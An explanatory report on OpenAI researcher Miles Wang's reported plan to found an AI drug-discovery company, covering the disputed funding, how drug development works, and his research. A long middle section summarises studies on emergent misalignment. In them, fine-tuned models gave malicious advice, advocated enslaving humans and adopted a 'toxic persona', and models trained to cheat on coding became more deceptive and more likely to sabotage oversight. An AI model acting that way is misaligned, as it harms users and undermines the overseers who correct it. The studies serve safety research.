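# Miles Wang's departure from OpenAI and his planned AI drug-discovery company

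## What has been reported about Miles Wang's new company, and what is disputed?

Miles Wang is an AI researcher who joined OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in March 2024. On 14 July 2026, the technology news site TechCrunch reported that he was leaving to start a company in drug discovery, the search for compounds worth testing in people. The company had no name or product, but investors were discussing valuing it at about $2 billion. Wang disputed part of the report.

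A day later, The Next Web's *An OpenAI researcher is leaving to build a $2bn AI drug startup* relayed that Wang was in talks to raise about $200 million, valuing the company at $2 billion. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm, was in discussions to lead the investment. Several other OpenAI researchers planned to leave with him, but their names and number were not disclosed. Two sources told TechCrunch that the company may build AI models that look for new uses for approved drugs and for drug candidates that failed in earlier trials.

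Wang disputed the funding figures and TechCrunch's description of the company. He offered no corrected numbers, so the true sum could be higher or lower. His specific objection to the description is not public, so the company might not work on old drugs at all, or they might be one project among several. Lightspeed declined to comment.

Wang left Harvard for OpenAI and had worked there for a little over two years by July 2026. He was on the reinforcement-learning team, which trains models by rewarding outputs that score well. He says his research covers alignment and safety (roughly, getting models to behave as their makers intend) and AI for science, particularly biology. He has studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave broadly. He also co-authored a laboratory study in which OpenAI's GPT-5 suggested changes to a cloning procedure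 and people ran the experiments, but none of this work involved taking a medicine through human trials.

### Who has confirmed what

The claims about Wang and his company rest on very different footings.

| Standing | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by a named party | Wang's research spans AI safety and AI for biology | Wang's own account |
| Confirmed by a named party | GPT-5 improved a cloning procedure in a study that Wang co-authored | OpenAI's report of the results |
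| Reported without a named source | Wang is leaving to found an AI drug-discovery company | TechCrunch; no confirmation from Wang or OpenAI |
| Reported without a named source | Several OpenAI colleagues plan to follow him | TechCrunch; no names given |
| Reported without a named source | Lightspeed may lead the investment | TechCrunch; Lightspeed declined to comment |
| Disputed by Wang | The company is raising about $200 million | TechCrunch; Wang gave no other figure |
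| Disputed by Wang | The valuation under discussion is $2 billion | TechCrunch; Wang gave no other figure |
| Disputed by Wang | The company may seek new uses for approved and failed drugs | Two unnamed sources; Wang disputes the description of the company, but which part is unclear |

Named parties have confirmed only facts about Wang's past. Wang reportedly disputed the funding and the description of the company, but the July coverage does not report him denying that he is leaving or that he plans to start something. Someone who objects to how his company is described presumably has some company in mind. This is a fairly weak inference from what he did not dispute, but it is still the best public evidence, short of an announcement, that a company of some kind was on the way.

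It is not known whether Wang has left OpenAI. The Next Web wrote in July that he "is leaving". Sina Finance's *OpenAI研究员拟创办AI制药公司 正以20亿美元估值洽谈* (2026), a one-paragraph Chinese news flash of 15 July, said he was "about to leave" and that colleagues were "expected" to join. Neither Wang nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed his exit since. Four news searches for his name on 6 December 2026, covering August onward, found no later news about him, including any company name, completed investment or named co-founders.

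Nearly five months of silence is weak evidence of whether the plan survived, because new companies often operate unannounced, or "in stealth", for a while. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science unit, left in April 2026, and his start-up, Warp Sciences, did not come out of stealth until 22 October.

Warp is separate from Wang's company, though it is also the one readers are most likely to mistake for it. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lightspeed led Warp's $215 million round. The July story about Wang also involved a founder from OpenAI, Lightspeed, a similar sum and a business in drug development. *DJ Patil, Manohar Paluri co-found firm to accelerate drug discovery* (Kumar, 2026) names Weil, Patil, Paluri and Solomon Reisberg as the people behind Warp, and does not include Wang. Warp is building an automated American laboratory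 for a later chemical step that drugmakers have long sent to Chinese contractors, and will not discover drugs itself. Lightspeed's investment in Warp does not settle whether the firm also backed Wang, since a venture firm can hold stakes in several companies in one field.

Some of the July coverage overstated what was known. The Next Web's headline refers to "a $2bn AI drug startup", but the article's first lines acknowledge that no funding is confirmed. Someone who read only the headline would think the company already existed and had a valuation. Sina Finance correctly described the company as planned but left out Wang's objection, so its readers could not tell that the numbers were disputed. Based on the public evidence in early December 2026, Wang, an OpenAI researcher, reportedly plans to start a drug company and disputes the reported terms.

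### What "in talks at $2 billion" means

A young company with no revenue pays for staff, computers and laboratories by selling part of itself. In a funding round, it issues new shares, which investors buy at a negotiated price. The money normally goes to the company, not the founder. The lead investor usually negotiates the price and main conditions and invests the most, and the others join on similar terms.

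As TechCrunch described it, Wang's funding round was still at the first stage, talks, with Lightspeed discussing whether to lead. The Next Web warned that the terms could change. If talks go well, the lead investor offers a term sheet, a short, mostly non-binding document that states the price and main conditions. Lawyers then draft the full contracts while the investor checks the company's affairs. The parties sign and the money moves only at the closing.

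The cash under discussion was $200 million, a tenth of the $2 billion valuation. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by all the shares in existence, including the many that nobody is selling, so it does not show how much investors have paid or how much money the company holds.

Another ambiguity that often causes confusion in reporting on start-ups is whether a valuation is pre-money (the company's worth before the new investment) or post-money (that worth plus the new cash). Stanciuc notes that Warp's $865 million valuation includes the new money, so it is post-money. Subtracting the $215 million investment gives a pre-money valuation of $650 million. The new investors' share is 215 divided by 865, or about 25%.

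The July coverage does not specify whether the $2 billion valuation of Wang's company is pre-money or post-money. If it is post-money, the new investors would get 10% for their $200 million (200/2,000) and would be valuing what Wang had already assembled at $1.8 billion. If it is pre-money, the company would be worth $2.2 billion after the round and the investors would hold about 9.1% (200/2,200). Either way, Wang, his colleagues and any earlier shareholders would keep about 90% of the company.

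### How a drug reaches patients

A typical drug project begins with a target, often a protein involved in a disease. Researchers search for a molecule that acts on it. The first promising molecule is rarely good enough, so chemists make variants, often hundreds or thousands of them, to strengthen the effect and reduce side effects. Warp wants to automate this step. Tests in cells and animals follow. Trials in people can start if the results are acceptable and the regulator (the Food and Drug Administration in the United States) raises no objection.

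A drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, usually in a few dozen volunteers, and helps establish what dose people can tolerate. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in patients who have the disease, perhaps a few hundred of them. Phase 3 tests whether it works in larger groups, sometimes thousands of people, and commonly compares it with a placebo or the existing treatment. The developer then submits its evidence to the regulator. Any approval is for a particular indication, meaning the disease or condition that the drug may be marketed to treat, so a company needs another approval to market the same drug for a second disease.

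Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) reports that a new drug in many cases takes 12 to 15 years to get from research to US approval. Fortune (2026) puts development at more than a decade and more than $2 billion, with 90% of candidates failing in clinical trials. The Next Web gives similar figures, about ten years and roughly $2.7 billion, but for clinical trials alone. Fortune's description is probably more accurate, because estimates of this size generally cover the whole development process and count the cost of failed drugs toward each successful one.

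About nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach the market. This failure rate explains much of the interest in old drugs, because each failed candidate leaves behind a molecule that somebody knows how to make and results from the trial phases it completed. It also explains why some people in the industry are unenthusiastic about AI systems that design new molecules. Noam Solomon, chief executive of the biotechnology company Immunai, called discovery the "lighter" problem and success in clinical trials the harder one. According to The Next Web, he was talking about a separate effort by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. His remark also applies to any newcomer whose expertise is in AI models.

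### Repurposing and rescue

The plan that TechCrunch's sources described would include both drug repurposing and drug rescue, since they mentioned approved drugs and failed ones. Drug repurposing means finding a new medical use for a drug that a regulator has already approved. Minoxidil, for example, was a blood-pressure medicine before it became a treatment for hair loss. Drug rescue means further developing a candidate that failed in earlier trials or that its owner abandoned.

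News coverage tends to conflate repurposing approved drugs with rescuing failed candidates, which differ mainly in how much is known about the compound. An approved drug has been through all three trial phases, and doctors may have prescribed it for years, while a failed candidate may have been given to a few dozen people. The Next Web explains the business logic by saying that a drug "already cleared for safety" can reach patients and revenue much faster than a new one. That fits repurposing well but rescue only partly. A candidate that did well in Phase 1 and then disappointed in Phase 2 has some human safety data, though from a small group. If a candidate failed because it harmed people, the earlier data are a reason for caution.

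Formation Bio, an American company, buys or licenses the rights to promising treatments that stalled for lack of resources, and sets up a separate company to manage each one. It uses AI to help design the trials and analyse the data. Ben Liu, its chief executive, came to the idea as a doctoral student at Oxford, according to Ámbito's *Quién es Ben Liu, el emprendedor que levantó u$d 600 millones*. He offered drug companies his ideas for treating Alzheimer's disease, but none accepted them, and he concluded that the companies already had more drugs than they had the money and staff to develop. In October 2026 Formation Bio announced a fund to acquire 10 to 15 stalled treatments over three to five years, mainly ones in Phases 1 and 2. These drugs have got past the early research but have not yet been shown to work in patients, so most of the scientific risk remains.

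But a drug that stalled for lack of money is a better prospect, other things being equal, than one that failed, because nobody has shown that it does not work. A failed drug has a bad result against it, at least for the disease and dose tested, so whoever revives it needs a reason to expect a different result, such as a new target disease or a narrower group of patients. TechCrunch's sources spoke of failed candidates, which are harder to revive. In September 2026, OpenAI led a financing of Biossil, a Toronto company that uses AI to give discarded drug candidates a second chance, according to Nichols (2026) in *Biossil hits unicorn status with new OpenAI-led financing*. If the disputed description of Wang's company is right, he would be competing with a business that OpenAI backs.

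## What did Wang's research on misaligned models find?

Wang is first author of *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI safety rather than medicine. The researchers tried to explain emergent misalignment, in which bad training in one narrow area can lead a model to misbehave more broadly. They released the paper in June 2025 and published it the following year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference.

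Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered the effect earlier in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, answered with code that contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code. It also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes advocated enslaving humans.

Flawed code alone does not seem to produce the effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley's group did not see it after training on secure code, or on much the same insecure code when the examples framed it as educational. The model may therefore have been learning something about the kind of assistant that would give such answers, and Wang and his colleagues looked for it.

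### How widely the effect appears

Wang and colleagues first checked that the effect was not limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields (health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science), along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set.

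To measure misalignment, the researchers asked each copy 44 unrelated questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for malice, and the misalignment score is the percentage graded 4 or 5. The researchers replaced garbled answers with new ones and read samples themselves to check the grader.

The original GPT-4o scored 0%, and copies trained on correct answers stayed aligned. In the four fields the paper breaks down in detail, copies trained on wrong advice scored between 56% and 71%. The insecure-code copy scored about 20%. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, gives an example from a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The retrained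 copy's first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of this difference, since models trained on obviously wrong advice more often gave absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent.

Safety training made little difference to these results. OpenAI has a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version scored 7% even before it was trained on wrong advice, because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas, and that training made it about as broadly malicious as the ordinary version. Among models of the GPT-4o family that were large enough to answer coherently, the bigger ones generally became more misaligned.

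The most informative experiments used reinforcement learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model copies thousands of finished answers, which might carry traces of malice from the model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning removes that possible source of misalignment, because the model learns only from the scores its own answers receive. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers about health, law, cars or code. The model also became misaligned in many of these tests, and the helpful-only version became more strongly misaligned.

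A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the scores seem unlikely to have taught o3-mini malice from scratch. Wang and colleagues concluded that the training was perhaps drawing on something already in the model. The written reasoning also supported this. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

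Other kinds of bad training had different results. Models that learned to cheat on real coding problems still scored 0% on the main measure, although they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. When the safety-trained GPT-4o was trained on ordinary human mistakes, such as poor answers to mathematics questions, it looked misaligned only when it was also becoming incoherent. The headline results are therefore less informative about everyday practice, because a developer is more likely to have sloppy human data than thousands of deliberately wrong answers.

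### How the researchers looked inside the model

A language model converts each piece of text, roughly a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. It then reworks the list in a series of layers. A person can rarely make sense of any one of these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns from a very large dictionary:

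*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a fixed pattern (a direction in the space of possible activations), and each *a* is the strength of that pattern in the text at hand. "Sparse" means almost all the strengths are zero. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million patterns, usually called features, and only 64 could be active at once. Researchers label each feature after the dictionary is built, by looking at the passages in which it is strongest.

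Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a middle layer of GPT-4o as it was after pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. They were betting that the concepts behind emergent misalignment had formed by then. The comparison went as follows:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the 44 test questions and averaged the strength of every feature in each.
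2. They ranked the features by how much they had grown and kept the top 1,000.
3. They raised each of these in the original model by adding a multiple of its pattern to the activations, so that *x* became *x* + α*d*. For the ones with the strongest effect, they also did the reverse in the misaligned models, using a negative α.
4. They read the passages that most activated the features that mattered.

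The third step, steering, separates causes from by-products, since a feature could grow during bad training without contributing to the bad behaviour. If raising a feature makes a healthy model malicious and lowering it makes a malicious model behave, it is probably one of the causes. Too strong a push turns the output into nonsense, so the researchers used the strongest one that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They ended up with ten features.

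### The "toxic persona"

One of the ten had a much larger effect than most of the others, although it ranked tenth by growth. Raising it in the original GPT-4o took the misalignment score from 0% to 57%, close to the result of training on thousands of wrong answers. Lowering it in the misaligned copies reduced their bad behaviour, which OpenAI says almost disappeared in the copy trained on insecure code but fell less in the one trained on bad legal information.

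In ordinary text, the feature is strongest in quotations from morally dubious people, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain in fan fiction. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character with no rules. Wang and colleagues therefore called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

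They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during pre-training, including some vile ones. Fine-tuning it on wrong advice then strengthens its tendency to imitate the vile speakers, because imitating them makes wrong advice more likely. The model also picks up those speakers' other habits.

To test part of this directly, they raised the toxic persona feature in the original model, changed nothing else, and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. Its predictions improved on all the sets of wrong advice and got worse on almost all the correct ones. Turning up the feature is therefore a shortcut that training could easily find, although the test does not show how training finds it.

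The 57% figure also combines very different results. When the toxic persona feature was strengthened, GPT-4o made illegal recommendations in 54% of the relevant tests but gave no wrong answers on the test of factual accuracy. The copies trained on wrong advice failed that test between 61% and 92% of the time. The feature explains the malicious behaviour much better than the factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the whole behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

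Monitoring the toxic persona feature might still help developers catch misalignment before the usual tests do. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

The researchers acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had questions that reliably brought it out. The fine-tuning was also brief, so the models were still similar enough for one autoencoder to work on both. Finding a problem that nobody has described yet, after months of varied training, would be much harder.

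### Repairing a misaligned model

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse, at least by the main measure. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had a misalignment score of 17.7% after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 small training steps, the score fell to 0.1%, reflecting a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. The paper gives the number of examples used as 120 in one place, 200 in another, and a few hundred in the abstract. All of these are a small fraction of the 6,000 examples that caused the misalignment.

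The repair was less complete on a wider set of tests. Some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed somewhat raised. Retraining on unrelated good examples may mostly stop bad behaviour from spreading to other areas, while leaving more of the original behaviour in place.

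The first analysis had concentrated on features that grew. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, by Tom Dupré la Tour, one of Wang's co-authors, examined those that shrank. The one that shrank most is especially active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, and in web text it responds to clear explanatory writing. Restoring it brought every misaligned model below 1% on both misalignment and incoherence. But for many of the features that best repaired models, lowering them in a healthy model had only a limited ability to cause misalignment. Dupré la Tour concluded that bad training both strengthens a harmful character and weakens the default one, which normally offers some protection.

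### Where the features come from

All of this work was on OpenAI's own models. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues in Germany tried the method on four models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* describes how they fine-tuned two versions of Google's Gemma, one of Meta's Llama and one of Alibaba's Qwen on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. All four became misaligned, at rates of roughly 17% to 35%.

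The features that grew were familiar ones, related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. In the largest model, Gemma 3, the researchers found a feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Raising it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most harmful fine-tuning. The effect was much weaker in the other models. In Qwen, the feature with the largest effect made only 16% of answers misaligned, less than fine-tuning did. These rates come from eight questions and a different grading scale, so the 62% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 57%.

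As a check, Vetter and colleagues also steered 50 randomly chosen features in each model. In the three models for which they give averages, the random features produced misalignment rates of 0.2% or less, so the disturbance from steering does not by itself make a model malicious. But only about a fifth of the features they had flagged as suspicious caused misalignment, and those that grew most during training were no more likely to do so. Some features that were good at causing misalignment were poor at correcting it. The same bad behaviour probably has more than one cause, and the idea of a single source of misalignment inside the model fits Gemma 3 better than the other models.

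The study mainly aimed to trace the features to their origins. The companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers instead searched one million web pages from an open collection for those that most activated the harmful features. Many came from blogs, political opinion pieces and fan sites describing fictional characters, with recurring themes of villainy, domination and coercion. The sarcasm features responded to mocking prose on almost any subject.

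More training on such pages mostly did not bring out the models' bad characters, as it might have if the pages were their source. When the researchers turned the pages into questions and answers but kept the human wording, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. They then had an AI model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these made Gemma 3 misaligned in 10.4% of answers, with much less incoherence. The rate was only 4.0% with questions and answers inspired by random pages, so the subject matter also contributed.

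This fits OpenAI's earlier result, in which human mistakes barely activated the toxic persona. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data has produced emergent misalignment. They suggest the bad character already exists after pre-training, and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant role. Model-written examples may simply be an efficient way of pointing to that character.

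### What remains unexplained

That suggestion is plausible but untested. The synthetic examples differed from the web pages in both format and machine-written phrasing, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects. Testing human-written questions and answers with the same content would help to do so. The experiments also do not show that villainous pages created the features. Testing this would require removing such pages before pre-training and checking whether the features still formed, which was beyond the group's computing budget.

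There is also some doubt about whether the features cause misalignment or are just a convenient way to describe it, because both groups identified the important ones by examining models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting the relevant patterns before anyone has trained a misaligned copy. That is better evidence of a pre-existing cause, and it supports the general idea behind Wang's paper.

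*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. On Wang's account, the assistant moves toward a bad character that is otherwise intact, though both could happen together. The paper proposes training a model on harmful data while keeping its portrayals of other characters steady. If the assistant still became malicious, the shift would not depend on that damage.

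For now, the claim that persona features can control emergent misalignment is well supported. It is much less clear how ordinary training activates these features, or whether they would reveal a problem that researchers had not already found.

### What this says about Wang as a founder

Wang's other work on related safety subjects includes an August 2025 paper on the worst risks that models with downloadable weights might pose, which is listed in *Miles Wang*, an index of his publications. He has also worked on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

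Wang's personal share of the persona-features work is hard to judge. The paper lists six of its eleven authors, including him, as core contributors, but doesn't specify who had which idea or ran which experiment. He is listed first, which suggests a leading role, and the central finding has held up reasonably well in other researchers' work. This is good evidence that he can help run a difficult research project on large AI models.

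Some of this would carry over to drug discovery. A protein that is more abundant in sick people may cause the disease or only result from it, and drug researchers often have to intervene to find out which, much as Wang and his colleagues did with features. If the company builds AI models to search for drugs, it will also need people who know how to train and test them.

But experiments on models are quick and easy to repeat. Vetter and colleagues needed 40 to 90 minutes to test one feature at one strength in their smaller models. Wang's work at OpenAI gave him no experience of running a Phase 2 trial, which can take years and, if the results disappoint, use up most of a young company's money.

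The Next Web called Wang an unusual founder for a funding round of this size, which seems fair. He looks well qualified to lead the company's AI research, but he would need experienced drug developers, and the July coverage mentioned none.

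## What had OpenAI's models shown in biology?

Wang's published work closest to drug discovery is a December 2025 laboratory study that tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine method of copying DNA. OpenAI ran the study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and reported the results in *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025). Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* describes the study as a joint effort by Wang and Nikolai Eroshenko, Red Queen Bio's chief scientist.

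Wang told Axios that the usual tests of AI models are a lot like student exams. In a wet lab, where people do physical experiments, a model's suggestion has to work on real materials, and the model can use the results to make a better one.

### How the cloning experiment worked

Biologists use molecular cloning to make many copies of a piece of DNA. In the assembly step, they join the piece to a small ring of DNA. In the transformation step, they get the ring into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Both steps waste much of the DNA. A bacterium that takes up a complete ring can grow into a visible colony, so biologists count the colonies to measure how well the procedure worked.

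The task suited an experiment with an AI model because the score was clear, the ingredients were known and results came back in a day or two. GPT-5 started from a commercial version of Gibson assembly, a 2009 method that joins DNA in one tube at one temperature. OpenAI let it ignore the single-step and single-temperature requirements, which left some obvious room for improvement.

In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten new versions of the assembly step. Scientists tested them and compared their colony counts with the standard procedure's, and the best results went into GPT-5's next prompt. The prompts followed a fixed format, and the scientists added no ideas of their own apart from clarifying questions. The five rounds covered 44 reactions, and the scientists measured each one once. GPT-5 also proposed 13 versions of the transformation step in a single round without feedback, and the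 scientists measured each of these once too. They then ran three independent repeats of the best candidates.

### What GPT-5 improved

The best new assembly procedure adds two proteins, gp32 and RecA, to the usual enzymes. Assembly depends on matching loose ends of DNA. The protein gp32 keeps the ends from tangling, and RecA helps matching ends pair up. The usual enzymes then seal the join. The procedure worked less well when the researchers left out RecA alone or both proteins, so the proteins seem to matter. The detailed explanation of how they work together is still a hypothesis.

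The best change to the transformation step was much simpler. GPT-5 suggested concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA. Biologists generally avoid doing this because they consider these cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it well.

The new enzymes increased the number of correct colonies 2.6-fold, and the change in cell handling increased it 36-fold. Together they gave a 79-fold improvement, the figure in OpenAI's headline. If the two gains were independent, the combined improvement would be about 94-fold (2.6 × 36), so the enzymes seem to have helped a little less once the cells were concentrated. With only three repeats, the difference could also be noise.

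Most of the 79-fold gain therefore came from concentrating the cells, which GPT-5 proposed before receiving any experimental results. The five rounds of feedback, which were the main point of the study, produced the 2.6-fold gain. OpenAI notes that an existing additive had already improved this kind of assembly by about 2.5-fold.

The ideas were partly new. OpenAI knew of no earlier laboratory method that relied on RecA and gp32 working together, although researchers had studied the pair before. Researchers had also concentrated cells before, but at an earlier stage of preparation, whereas GPT-5's version works with cells bought ready-made. OpenAI does not expect the new assembly procedure to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

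Wang told Axios the result was "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology," though he thought it fair to call it a novel improvement. Eroshenko had been unsure whether GPT-5 would do more than repeat published research, but then saw "some glimpses of creativity".

Higher efficiency is more useful to people who build collections of many thousands of DNA variants, such as protein engineers, than to someone who wants to copy a single gene. Copying one gene may require only one correct colony, which the standard procedure usually provides.

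### Why many of the best results shrank

When the researchers retested the top eight assembly reactions, many showed smaller gains than before. The strongest reaction that held up came from the fifth round.

Some shrinkage is normal when people pick the best of many noisy single measurements. Suppose all 44 reactions had been equally good, and chance typically moved a colony count up or down by 30%. The luckiest reaction would have looked about two-thirds better than average, and that advantage would have vanished on a second try. Reactions do differ in quality, so those at the top of a list like this tend to be better than average, but they also tend to have benefited from chance.

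OpenAI also suggests a biological reason. Many of the high scorers belonged to one family of reactions, which probably left one of the two joins in the DNA ring unsealed for the bacteria to repair. That made the results erratic, with an occasional "jackpot". Since the best results went into the next prompt, one jackpot was enough to keep GPT-5 working on the same family. Repeating each measurement would have made the search slower but less vulnerable to flukes.

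The 79-fold figure is more reliable than the screening results because it comes from the three repeats, but it applies only to one gene, one DNA ring and one laboratory's setup.

Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that takes instructions in plain English and carries out the cloning procedure. They tested it on the best reaction from the first round, not the final 79-fold procedure. That reaction beat the standard procedure 2.13-fold when the robot ran it and 2.39-fold when people did. But the robot produced roughly a tenth as many colonies overall. A robot like this could already help rank procedures, but it would be a poor choice for anyone who needed many colonies.

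### A written test of scientific reasoning

Wang is also the first-listed author of *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, or standard set of problems, for comparing AI models. The team collected several hundred new questions in physics, chemistry and biology and published 160 of them. They kept the rest private to check whether later models had seen the published ones in training.

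Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote 100 of the benchmark's published questions, all short-answer. Working scientists wrote the other 60, each based on a problem that might come up in a doctoral researcher's work and take at least three to five hours. GPT-5 graded the answers to these 60 on a ten-point scale that also gave credit for correct intermediate steps, and seven points counted as a success.

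GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, scored 77% on the olympiad questions but only 25% on the research questions, the same research score as the older GPT-5. The writers had dropped or changed questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, which probably put OpenAI's models at some disadvantage against their rivals. Only 20 of the published research questions are about biology, so one answer moves a model's biology score by five percentage points.

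These scores date from the benchmark's launch, so they are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. On GPQA, an older set of hard science questions, GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023 and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later.

### Cheaper protein production

In February 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger version of the same kind of loop, in which robots replaced people for most of the laboratory work. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of machinery taken from cells, without growing the cells themselves. GPT-5 designed recipes for the mixture, the robots tested them, and the results went back to GPT-5.

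Over six months, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes. It normally ran each one four times on the same plate, so its results were less likely to be due to luck than those of the cloning study. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cheapest recipe made a standard test protein for $422 per gram. The previous record, from a group led by Michael Jewett, was $698. The new recipe also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

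GPT-5's share of the saving is difficult to establish. The largest improvement came in the fourth of the six rounds, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer, data-analysis software and the paper describing Jewett's record. At about the same time, Ginkgo's staff improved the cell extract and the DNA that goes into the mixture. Any of these changes might have caused much of the improvement.

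By the paper's figures, a litre of Jewett's mixture cost $1,676, while a litre of the new one works out at about $1,280. Most of the difference comes from using less cell extract and DNA, but the laboratory used fixed amounts of both in every reaction, so GPT-5 was not responsible for that saving. GPT-5's work accounts for the cheaper chemicals and probably some of the higher protein yield, though the improved extract may also have raised the yield.

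In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said that humans set the overall objective and the limits within which GPT-5 could work, and that GPT-5 filled in the details of the experiments.

GPT-5 made few serious mistakes within those limits. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of its 480 plate designs. In one, a unit conversion error produced a plate that contained only two sugars and made no protein, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*.

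A more serious limit is that the team had optimised the mixture for one protein. When they tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six showed up on a standard gel, although a different test detected nine.

### A model built for the life sciences

OpenAI had used general-purpose models in its earlier laboratory studies. In April 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a model it had adapted for biology and drug discovery. The model can search scientific databases, analyse genetic data and help plan experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names the drugmakers Amgen and Moderna among the early customers.

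In early tests, Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven research tasks in LABBench2, with the biggest gain on designing cloning experiments. In another test, Rosalind predicted how unpublished RNA sequences from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics would function. Its best attempts out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts. Taking the best of ten overstates how well a model usually performs, much as taking the best of 44 measurements overstated how well the cloning reactions worked.

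OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes a June 2026 update, built on the newer GPT-5.5. OpenAI compared the two models on three of its own specialised tests and on a broader one, LifeSciBench. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) described the broader test in detail. 173 scientists with experience in biotechnology or drug companies wrote its 750 tasks.

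| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabWorkBench | Link changes in real laboratory procedures to their results | 55.8% | 63.2% |
| MedChemBench | Answer questions about designing and making drug molecules | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| GeneBench | Carry out long analyses of genetic and related data | 20.4% | 21.6% |
| LifeSciBench | Complete varied tasks from industry research | 25.7% | 36.1% |

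LabWorkBench is the closest of these to the cloning study. OpenAI built it from private laboratory data that models are unlikely to have seen in training, so Rosalind's lead of about seven percentage points probably doesn't come only from memorization. The gains in drug chemistry and genetics were much smaller. All four are OpenAI's own tests of its own models, and differences in scores between tests are weak evidence of which kind of work is harder.

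The LifeSciBench results also show where Rosalind struggled in mid-2026. Rosalind passed 45.1% of text-only tasks, but 28.1% of those that came with figures, data files or web links. It passed 14.8% of questions with a numerical answer. Exact answers leave less room for partial success, which may partly explain the low numerical score. But a researcher who needs a precise quantity or DNA sequence cannot do much with one that is nearly right.

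Rosalind did better on translation tasks, which involve connecting laboratory evidence to its likely consequences for patients. It passed 57.7% of them, compared with 36.8% for GPT-5.5. These tasks are the part of LifeSciBench most relevant to finding new uses for old drugs, which requires judging whether a result in cells or animals is likely to matter in people.

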